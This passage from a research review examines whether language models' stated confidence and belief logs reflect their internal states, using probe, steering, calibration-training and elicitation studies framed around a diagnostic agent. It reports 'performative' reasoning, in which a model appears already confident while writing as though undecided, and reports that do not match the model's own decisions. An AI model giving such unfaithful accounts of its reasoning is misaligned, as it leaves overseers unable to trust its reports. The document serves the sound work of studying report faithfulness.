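Kumaran and colleagues had four models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then answer them again with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence from the first round predicted whether a model abstained in the second. Token probabilities were good predictors, and adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for question difficulty. Stated confidence helped although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

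The researchers then trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it gave its first answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated in a separate request, and token probabilities could not explain 27 of those 39 percentage points. Activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost nothing, so the probes were not simply detecting the topic. This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a state the model was already in when it answered.

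Kumaran also led *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which reached a similar conclusion by intervening on activations, including copying them from one run into another. The model appears to store an assessment of its answer just after writing it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked how confident it is. If so, the guessing-game objection applies less strongly to confidence in an answer the model has already given.

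Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect of steering came through a shift in token probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% through a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

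This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers built the direction by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly preferred one. The direction may therefore partly represent a general willingness to answer, similar to the readiness to commit that Kumaran described in later work. The 67% has a related problem, because abstaining was one of the options, and a fall in its token probability is almost the same as a lower chance of abstaining. The experiment also did not steer stated confidence, so the link between stated confidence and abstention remains a correlation.

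Gemma's activations only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct (AUROC 0.59). The information they carried about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (0.51, about chance). So Gemma did not seem to be withholding answers because of a hidden signal that they were wrong.

### A poor readout or outside information

Miao and Ungar argue that overconfidence is a "readout failure", meaning that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when writing its report. The probe may instead do better because it was trained on labels that show how often the model was right, which is information the model may never have had.

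Results from Sarfati and colleagues help separate these explanations. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 trained to forecast. They also tested two general models from the GLM family. For each model, the probe estimated the chance that the model's forecast was correct.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, report | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
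| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe and the report separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, but the report had twice the calibration error. This gap is weak evidence of a better signal inside the model, because anyone with the same labels could correct the report without looking at the activations. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of the overconfidence without changing the AUROC, because the forecasts would stay in the same order.

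An experiment on math problems supports this. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidences, using labels to correct those confidences gave a slightly lower calibration error (0.125) than the probe did (0.143).

Ranking is the better test because relabelling the scale cannot improve it. On ranking, the GLM results support the readout explanation. After Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the reasoning revealed an answer or a probability, the probe's advantage in GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15). In GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval that just included zero. So at least one model's activations contained information about its accuracy that was missing from its report.

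That information may not have been in a form the model could use. The probe could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, as in the example of skin and heart diseases. A developer could check this by training a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions and answers. If the second probe did equally well, the information would be about the questions, and the first model would have no special access to it.

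Miao and Ungar found directions for stated confidence in base models that also steered the versions trained to follow instructions, which tend to be more overconfident. They suggest that the model's internal estimate of accuracy survives this training but is no longer reflected in the confidence it states. However, they transferred the direction for stated confidence, so their result shows that the trained models can be pushed to write lower numbers. It doesn't show whether the estimate of accuracy survived.

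The readout explanation is therefore plausible for ranking in some models but poorly supported for calibration. It also concerns whether reports are accurate, not whether they are faithful. If a model does not use its best internal signal either when it reports or when it acts, its report is inaccurate but faithful.

### Changes when evidence is added or removed

Sarfati and colleagues also measured changes in the model's stated probability and in the output of a correctness probe, and changes matter more for a log. They took 354 forecasting questions and removed one news article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons between full and reduced prompts. In another 489 cases, they added a single misleading article.

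The sizes of the changes in the report and the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565, which rose to 0.641 when the researchers took direction into account. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. This is the most direct evidence here that stated probabilities track something inside the model as the evidence varies.

The written reasoning was a much poorer guide to changes in the stated probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article, the size of the change in the reasoning text had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the stated probability. In 107 of the 460 cases where the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, the text changed no more than it would have by chance. Even in those cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. A developer who checked the reasoning to explain a change in the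 logged probability would often find no explanation.

The two correlations aren't strictly comparable. The text measure counts how much the wording changed, which is a poor indicator of which way the argument moved. The probe's correlation also pools removed and added articles, and if the misleading articles caused larger changes, pooling them would raise the correlation.

There are also three reasons not to treat these changes as belief updates of the kind a diagnostic log records:

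- The probability is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the model gives X a probability of 0.7 with the article and Y a probability of 0.7 without it, the recorded change is zero, although the model has switched answers.
- The two prompts are separate fresh conversations, so the comparison misses any effect of an answer the model has already settled on.
- Rank correlations don't show whether the changes are the right size.

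The misleading articles could also help test what the probe measures. A false article that persuades the model should make it more confident and less likely to be right. If the probe's output then rises with the report, the probe is tracking the model's confidence, but if it falls, the probe is picking up a sign of error that the report does not reflect. Pooling the two kinds of change hides which of these happened.

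### Changes while the model reasons

Most attempts to follow beliefs within a single run have studied written reasoning. An early experiment, described in a forum post, tested Qwen1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, none trained for reasoning, on arithmetic questions with three options. Probes on single tokens could hardly predict the final answer until the model had written out that answer's value. Cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer worked little better, even 60–80% of the way through.

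A second set of probes in that experiment seemed to detect beliefs forming as the models reasoned. The probes had instead learned that the models favoured different answer letters at different points in the reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared once the researcher balanced the data. A probe on a diagnostic agent could mislead in the same way if, for example, the agent tended to name common diseases early in a consultation and rare ones later.

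Boppana and colleagues had much more success with larger models trained to reason. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning: the attention probe, cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, and a monitor. The monitor, another model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the option the reasoning was heading towards or indicated that it was too early to tell.

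On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the difference in rate of improvement between the monitor and each of the other methods. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became available.

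| Comparison | DeepSeek-R1, recall | DeepSeek-R1, hard science | GPT-OSS, recall | GPT-OSS, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| Forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The probes' smaller lead on the science questions is unlikely to come from poor transfer. They were trained only on the recall questions, but the forced answers, which need no training, show the same contrast. The difference in difficulty may also explain much of the early forum result, since a model can't have the answer to an arithmetic problem until it has done the calculation. The choice of probe also mattered, because single-token probes failed on DeepSeek-R1 too.

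Boppana and colleagues call the early reasoning on easy questions performative because the model is already confident but keeps writing as though it were undecided. In one example, the probe gave over 90% to one meaning of "New World Order" from the first step, while the text went through all four options three times. The later reasoning often added little, since stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% on the recall questions kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

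But an answer can be predictable without the model being confident in it. The probe was trained to predict the model's final answer, so its output for disease B could be close to 1 from the start even if the model gave B a probability of only 0.57. If the model then discussed A and C as serious possibilities, it would be reporting its uncertainty honestly. Comparing the probe with a stated distribution would show which description was right, but Boppana and colleagues did not ask for one. The monitor's instructions also told it to hold back when in doubt, which accounts for some of its delay.

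They then asked whether changes of mind in the text go with changes in the probe. The monitor marked the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 did one of these in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. Such turns were therefore only about twice as common in the less confident responses, although the paper's abstract states that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe.

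The timing was even less consistent. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20% between two steps, and looked for a written change of mind within ten steps. On the recall questions, but not the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written changes of mind were about twice as common after a shift as in other stretches of text. For GPT-OSS, the written changes sometimes came before the shifts, and the results depended heavily on the size of the shift and the length of the window. Some individual cases fit well. On a question about Python, for example, the text mentioned a difference between versions of the language and the probe's answer changed at about the same point.

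Because an attention probe combines activations from the whole text so far, it may react slowly to one new sentence, which could make the measured timing less precise. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that "wait, let me reconsider" marks when the model's likely answer changed.

Sarfati and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Reasoning Theater*, found that reasoning also made little difference in a larger forecasting model with 32 billion parameters. They had the model answer questions both immediately and after reasoning. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning on 67% of questions, and average stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

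This result is compatible with that of Smolin and Wilder, who traced about half of the variation in a case's stated probabilities to the reasoning that came first. Sarfati and colleagues averaged ten runs per question, which removes most of the effect of differences in reasoning between runs. Reasoning can change the report in the single run that a log records and still leave the average report for the question almost unchanged.

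### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a model's stated probabilities over several candidates, as evidence arrived, with a probe's probabilities for the same candidates. The probes of Boppana and colleagues gave a distribution over four options, but there was no stated distribution to compare it with. Sarfati and colleagues, and Miao and Ungar, had stated numbers, but each number was a confidence in a single answer. Samanta and colleagues followed distributions over many turns, but read them from the option tokens rather than from activations.

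*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closest to making this comparison. Its agents move around a grid, pick up a key and deal with a door. At each step, the researchers use probes to estimate the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, then combine these estimates into a distribution over possible states. They also ask the model about the same features, but they analyse its answers separately, checking whether the top answer is right and how spread out the probabilities are. They use only the probes to measure the gap between belief and action.

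A direct comparison would apply the same design to a diagnostic task. At every new finding, researchers would ask for a stated distribution in one fork and apply a probe to the activations that the original run had computed before the question. For each pair of diseases, they would compare the change in the reported log-odds with the change in the probe's log-odds. They would have to train the probe on something other than the final answer, or allow for the fact that a probe trained on the final answer turns a slight preference into near certainty.

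Even this would not show how firmly the model holds each probability. For a coin of unknown bias, the rule given earlier puts the chance of heads at 0.67 both after three heads in four flips and after 199 heads in 298. Two tails in a row would lower it to 0.50 in the first case but only to 0.66 in the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies this difference by presenting the probability of heads to models in several ways, ranging from an assumption to a value they are told to keep whatever the coin does. A report and a probe could both give 0.67 without showing how far the next finding would move the model. Researchers would need to compare them before and after findings of different strengths, and then steer along the probe's directions to see whether the stated distribution and the choice of the next test change together.

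## Training models to state better probabilities

Training changes a model's weights, so its effect on stated confidence lasts, whereas steering works only while it is being applied. Most training methods compare the confidence a model states with whether its answer was right, because correct answers are easy to obtain and there is no equivalent record of what the model believes. This can make the stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make it more faithful to the model's beliefs.

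### Turning outcomes into a training signal

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. At the point where the number belongs, their software reads the token probability of each possible number and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Training then reduces a loss called the tokenised Brier score:

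loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i ÷ 100)²

Here qᵢ is the model's probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 0.667 chance of being right. If it always reports p, its expected loss is:

0.667 × (1 − p)² + 0.333 × p²

This comes to 0.222 for a report of 67% and 0.302 for a report of 95%. The 95% report does better when the answer is right, but its large loss when the answer is wrong outweighs that gain. Over many questions, training therefore makes the model more likely to write "67" and less likely to write "95", although nobody has told it that 67 is correct.

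The loss also penalises inconsistency. A model that wrote 57 half the time and 77 the other half would average 67, but its expected loss would be 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 67. In principle, this kind of training should reduce the sampling noise in a log.

The researchers trained three small models on general-knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on a set of similar questions and four other sets. The table gives averages over all five sets.

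| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Calibration depended on the type of training questions. Llama's calibration error on the general-knowledge questions was 0.04 after training on that kind of question, but 0.23 after training on school math. Its accuracy also fell on every set, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

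### Getting models to use low numbers

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response with stated confidence p scores 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. As with the Brier score, the average score is best when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If that chance is c, the best average score is c², so the model also scores higher by being right more often.

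In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average confidence fell from 87% to 40% and calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. But the model became too cautious on some questions. On one set of trivia questions, it was right 68% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 48%, so its calibration error there hardly improved.

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior, and show why training struggles to change it. If πᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, then:

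push towards i = πᵢ × (expected reward for i − average expected reward)

In the earlier case, the true chance is 0.667 and the reward is minus the squared error. If the model writes only 67 or 95, each half the time, the push towards 67 is 0.020. If it writes 67 only 2% of the time, the push is 0.0016, about 13 times weaker, even though 67 is the better report by the same margin. The same formula applies to the tokenised Brier score, although that method takes account of numbers the model would rarely sample.

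Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with an existing method that rewards both accuracy and calibration. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Training can also fail because the examples include too few low confidence targets, as Cacioli (2026) found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and Cacioli trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target. The preregistered plan excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers, but this removed nearly all the low targets. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed by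 its preregistered criteria.

After seeing the first result, Cacioli decided to train the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 when the targets were shuffled between questions. But the model now wrote 5% or 95% almost every time, and its answers were right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. In a log with only these two values, most updates would appear as no change and the rest as a jump of 5.9 in log-odds. Accuracy was still only 49.7%, so some of the gain in AUROC may come from the model giving answers that were easier to judge. The study covers only one model and one training run.

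Despite the paper's title, the targets measure correctness as well as self-consistency, because counting right answers requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5%. That target makes sense for calibration, but it is the opposite of what one would infer from the model's answer distribution.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is 0.6. They then select equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses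 but reasoning only from the right ones. This avoids the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to solve, while keeping the low targets.

This stage improved average calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With the method used earlier on Qwen3 8B, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

### Why better calibration can make a log less faithful

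All four studies train models to report probabilities that match outcomes, and none rewards agreement between those reports and the model's own decisions. Suppose a diagnostic agent stops asking questions too early because it is overconfident. It reports 95% confidence in its diagnosis and acts on that confidence, but it is right only two thirds of the time. Training on outcomes would move the report to 67%. If nothing else changed, the agent would stop just as early, and a developer who saw 67% followed by a final diagnosis would conclude that it was reluctant to ask more questions, whereas the original 95% report would have pointed to overconfidence, the real cause.

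Training could also make the report more faithful, if the agent had been acting on a belief of 67% all along but stating a higher probability. Or it could lower both the belief and the report, so that the agent asked more questions. The calibration error would fall by the same amount in all three cases, so measuring it wouldn't show which one had happened.

Decisions with stated payoffs could. Suppose a right diagnosis gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and waiting gains nothing, so that committing is worthwhile only above 80%. If the agent follows these payoffs, there are three possible results:

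| What training changed | Decision before training | Decision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the report, from a belief of 95% | Commits | Commits |
| Only the report, from a belief of 67% | Waits | Waits |
| The belief and the report | Commits | Waits |

None of the four studies included a test like this. Several used the reports to control what happened next, but they did so through the researchers' software or instructions. Li, Wu and colleagues told the model to revise any answer with a confidence below 50%. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, software used the stated confidence to decide when to search for documents. This raised the share of exactly correct answers to 41.6%, compared with 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when searching every time. The experiment doesn't show whether the model itself would have chosen to search when it stated a low confidence.

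*ConfTuner* also shows that ratings can be better calibrated without being more faithful. It trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers, but Llama's ratings can't be reports of GPT-4o's beliefs. A model trained on outcomes might also rate its own answers as an observer would, by learning which questions tend to be answered wrongly.

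Two of the studies looked for a link between the trained reports and the model's internal state. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's final activations without changing the rest of the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.592 for the original reports and 0.674 after full training. The activations therefore already contained enough information for most of the improvement, but a probe trained on outcomes doesn't show that the model was using that information.

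Guo and colleagues found that training changed the model's token probabilities mainly at the confidence number, where the activations kept almost the same structure in every layer. Altering the activations there had little effect, while altering them at random points in the reasoning had more, so the number seems to depend on information from earlier in the text. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had, though they consider the evidence from altering activations only suggestive. Training would also change mainly the number if it corrected the model's stated confidence but left its decisions alone.

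The researchers trained a second model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. It received 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. The reported averages imply that the trained model used the marker in 82% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, up from 46% and 3%. This training changed the activations in the later layers much more, and the researchers interpret this change as a new internal state for signalling uncertainty. A probe at the first marker could partly predict which marked answers were wrong (AUROC 0.74), so the model had information about its accuracy that the marker didn't convey.

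Cacioli probed Gemma's activations only before training. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.774 for the model's reports after training. Wang and colleagues compared the model's confidence with whether its answers were correct, but did not test whether that confidence matched an internal state or the model's later choices.

### Training the update itself

Outcome scores could in principle train belief updates too. If a model stated a full distribution after every finding, and a proper scoring rule compared each one with the final diagnosis, the model would score best by reporting the posterior at every step. But the studies above trained models to give only a confidence in one answer, or a marker, on questions with fixed facts, so they give little reason to expect the trained models to update correctly over a consultation.

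Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, come closer by giving the model a belief to copy at every turn. Their teacher is a conventional program that plays three guessing games. It knows the possible solutions and how likely each reply is under each one, so it can calculate its belief and ask the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. One version uses an exact or nearly exact posterior. The other is variational, meaning that it considers only distributions q of a simple form and chooses the one that maximises:

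average log-likelihood of the reply under q − KL divergence of q from the previous belief

If q could take any form, the maximum would occur at the posterior from Bayes' rule. Llama 3.1 8B then learned from records of the variational teacher's games, copying either the teacher's actions alone or its written belief followed by each action.

| Game | What the model writes as its belief | Result, actions only | Result, belief and actions |
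|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden circuit | Probability that each of 24 bits is 1 | 92.0% solved | 92.7% solved |
| Recommend a film | Estimated importance of eight attributes to the user | 8.5% found the best film | 34.5% found the best film |
| Guess a word | Words not yet ruled out | 19.2 guesses | 3.4 guesses |

Writing the belief helped most when the model had to work out its decision from the replies. It helped less in the circuit game, where most of the replies were part of the answer. The circuit game is also the only one of the three in which the model writes probabilities.

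The researchers compared the written beliefs with the probabilities Bayes' rule would give for the questions the model had asked. In the circuit game, the final probabilities were off by an average of only 0.005 per bit. But by then the model had usually seen 18 of the 24 bits and could deduce the rest, so nearly every correct probability was 0 or 1. A model could pass this check even if it had updated badly earlier in the game.

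The word game is a better test of updating because the list was checked at every turn after the first. The list was exactly right 72% of the time. A second model trained on the same data scored 84%, so the result varies between training runs.

Unlike the outcome-based studies, this one also checked whether the model's decisions followed its report. The final answer matched the written probabilities in 97% of circuit games, and the recommended film had the highest written score in 98% of film games. The model's errors were also consistent with its report. In 7 of the 9 word games it never solved, it had wrongly dropped the secret word from its list and then repeated one guess until its attempts ran out.

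This is good evidence that the written belief and the final decision are linked, but the model might produce both from the same hidden computation. Changing one entry in the written belief and letting the model continue would show whether the decision depends on what it wrote. The checks also don't cover how the model chooses questions, which matters most for explaining a diagnostic agent. In the circuit game, the model that wrote no beliefs chose the most informative question 95.4% of the time, almost as often as the one that wrote them (96.6%), so it didn't need a written belief to choose good questions.

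The training also teaches the model a new procedure in which writing down a belief is one of the steps, rather than teaching it to describe beliefs it already had. *MedClarify* similarly uses its recorded distribution to choose questions. Such a log can be faithful because the model uses it, but the log then has to stay in the model's context.

Models trained on two of the games did no better on the third than the untrained model. Li, Chang and Garcia note that Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported transfer to new recommendation and shopping tasks after training models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, but that those models didn't have to choose their own questions. Training a diagnostic agent this way would probably require a teacher built for diagnosis, with a likelihood for every finding under every disease. The agent would learn any errors in those likelihoods along with the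 updates.

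## Whether asking for the report changes the model's behaviour

A developer who adds a belief log to a diagnostic agent also changes what the agent reads. Besides the patient's answers, its context now includes the request for probabilities, the description of the logging tool and every earlier entry. Any of these could affect which test the agent orders next or when it stops. Psychologists call this effect reactivity. A log that causes it could be faithful and still be of little use, because it would describe an agent that behaves differently from the one the developer wanted to understand.

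Asking for a probability can also produce one that the model was not using. Suppose an agent is about to order a blood test and has not considered a clot in the lung. If researchers ask it in a copy of the conversation how likely a clot is, it may answer 20%. The original run continues as before, but the log now contains a probability that played no part in the choice of test.

A developer can detect the first effect by comparing the behaviour of runs with and without the report, and the second by asking different questions at the same point in one run and comparing the answers.

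### When the question is evidence

Suppose a friend asks how likely it is that she has won the lottery. Before she spoke, the right answer was one in several million. But winners are much more likely to ask this than losers are, so a sensible listener should raise the estimate. The answer is then the probability of a win given that she asked, which differs from the probability the listener held a moment earlier. By Bayes' rule:

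odds after the question = odds before × P(question | true) ÷ P(question | false)

Language models learn from text in which people usually have a reason for asking about a disease. If a model has learned that people ask about a disease twice as often when the patient has it, each question about a disease should double the model's odds that the patient has that disease. The table applies this to the three-disease case, with a separate copy of the conversation for each disease.

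| Disease | Before the question | Report when asked about it alone | Report after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.456 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.228 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.000 |

Each report is correct given that someone asked about that disease, but the three add up to 1.46 because each rests on different evidence. Normalising them doesn't recover the original distribution, since the ratio of B to A is 0.69 instead of 0.60. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found totals well above 100% when they asked about options one at a time, which fits this account, although overconfidence alone would produce the same pattern.

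If asking the question always doubles the odds, the effect cancels out of the updates. It doesn't cancel if the question is stronger evidence at some points than at others. For example, software might ask about heart disease only after an abnormal heart tracing. The question would then be evidence that someone considers the tracing important, and the reported update would reflect both the tracing and the question.

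Asking about the whole list of diseases at every step, in the same words, mostly keeps the model from treating the question as evidence for one of them, though the question still favours listed diseases over unlisted ones. Telling the model to ignore the question is less reliable, because people who have a reason for asking often say that they don't. A developer could measure the effect by telling the model in half of the copies that the software picked the disease at random from a long list. If the reports were lower in those copies, the model had been treating the question as evidence.

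### Reactivity in people

Experiments on people show that asking for a belief can change how they perform, but not always in the same direction. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) compared people who rated their confidence during a task with two other groups. One group gave a rating unrelated to the task, and the other gave the same unrelated rating with the word "confident" added to its wording. The results suggest that the word itself changed performance, whether or not people had to reflect on the task. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the word from the confidence rating.

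The timing of the request may matter too. In three studies reported in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) asked people for their confidence at the same moment as a judgment about what they saw. They expected this timing to make any interference easier to detect, and people's judgments did become less accurate. They suggest that confidence relies partly on different evidence from the decision, and they describe earlier findings on the direction of the effect as mixed.

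*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review, gives one reason why findings in this literature are hard to combine. Studies of confidence ratings have looked for reactivity mainly in complex reasoning, while studies of people's predictions of what they will remember use memory tasks. A difference in reactivity between the two kinds of rating could therefore come from the tasks.

Economists have found similar effects in games. *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (Croson, 2000) used a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player does best by contributing nothing but the group does best if everyone contributes. Players cooperated less if they had to guess what the others would do before choosing their own moves. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) studied hedging. Someone who is paid both for the result of a game and for predicting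 the partner's move can insure against a bad result by predicting the move that would cause it. The study found that this was not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge was very prominent.

A diagnostic agent has no such reason to hedge unless its prompt or training rewards both the report and the diagnosis. Croson's result is more relevant, because asking players to guess what the others will do draws their attention to something that matters to their own choice. Asking an agent to list candidate diseases could have the same effect. These experiments can't be used to predict which way a model's behaviour would change, since the causes in people may not exist in models.

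### Removing the request for confidence

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models, and also ran their eight tasks without asking for confidence. In the table, accuracy is scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, and answer probability is the average token probability of the chosen option.

| Models and prompt | Accuracy, with and without the request | Answer probability, with and without the request |
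|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | 0.405 and 0.405 | 0.569 and 0.617 |
| Base models, second prompt | 0.413 and 0.405 | 0.596 and 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.367 and 0.370 | 0.875 and 0.881 |

Asking for the report made no detectable difference to accuracy. It lowered the base models' answer probability by 5 percentage points with one prompt and 2 with the other, and both differences are statistically significant. The difference in the instruction-tuned models was small and not statistically significant.

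The larger difference may not come entirely from the request. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, removing the request from the first prompt also removes the opening instructions on how to format the answer. The second prompt has no such instructions, so it provides the cleaner comparison. But removing its request also removes the confidence scores of 4 and 5 out of 10 from the two worked examples, and those middling scores could have made the models less sure of their answers. The two ways of asking differed from each other by 2.7 points, more than the second differed from not asking.

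This is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants a single confidence score from a chat model. But average accuracy can stay the same even if the request changes individual answers, correcting some and spoiling others. The test could also have missed a small change in the average, because the statistics reported for the instruction-tuned models imply a margin of error of about two points in either direction.

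The design also leaves out most of what happens in a consultation. The models wrote each answer before their confidence in it, so the number couldn't affect the answer. They answered each question separately, so no earlier report was in the context. They didn't have to choose tests or decide when to stop.

Zhang and colleagues found a stronger effect on the reports. They put a short remark before the task for three models and measured the average stated confidence and the correlation between stated confidence and token probability.

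| Remark before the task | Stated confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Even irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the reported confidence slightly on average and reduced its correlation with the token probabilities by a third to a half. A developer who rewrites the agent's instructions halfway through a project could therefore change the reports without changing the question that asks for them.

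### Showing a model its earlier answer

Unlike a one-off request, a log entry stays in the context for later turns. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by controlling whether a model could see its own earlier answer.

Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt asked for a final choice, and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers also invented another model, said to be right between 50% and 100% of the time. They could make its answer agree with Gemma's or contradict it, or leave it out of the prompt. They measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities.

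| Other model's answer | Gemma changed its answer, first answer hidden | Gemma changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | About 12% (implied by the averages) | 0% |
| Contradicts Gemma's | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average over all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

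Kumaran and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model simply copies the answer shown to it. They asked which of two numbers was even and, in some runs, replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and the correct one only 8.8% of the time, so its answer still depended on the question. In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed that answer about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

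A belief log normally sits in the model's own messages, which is where this bias appeared. If log entries work the same way, an agent that has written down A as its leading diagnosis will be slower to abandon A than it would be without a log, and it may order fewer tests that could rule A out. Moving earlier entries into a message from the software might weaken the effect, though nobody in this study tried it with probabilities.

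A log that affects behaviour in this way could look more accurate. When the other model disagreed, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.30 below what Bayes' rule would give if its first answer was hidden, and 0.09 above if the answer was visible. The visible answer brought Gemma closer to Bayes' rule because its tendency to keep its first answer offset its overreaction to criticism. Someone who judged the two versions only by their distance from the reference posterior would therefore choose the one with the visible answer, even though it combines two biases.

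The comparison with a belief log has limits. Gemma saw a definite choice, whereas an entry that gives A 0.40 and B 0.35 commits the model to much less. The new information was also another model's opinion, which may affect a model differently from a laboratory result. But the difference between 0% and 12% doesn't depend on the advice, so it is the best evidence here that a model's own earlier words can affect its next decision.

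### What a tool's description can do

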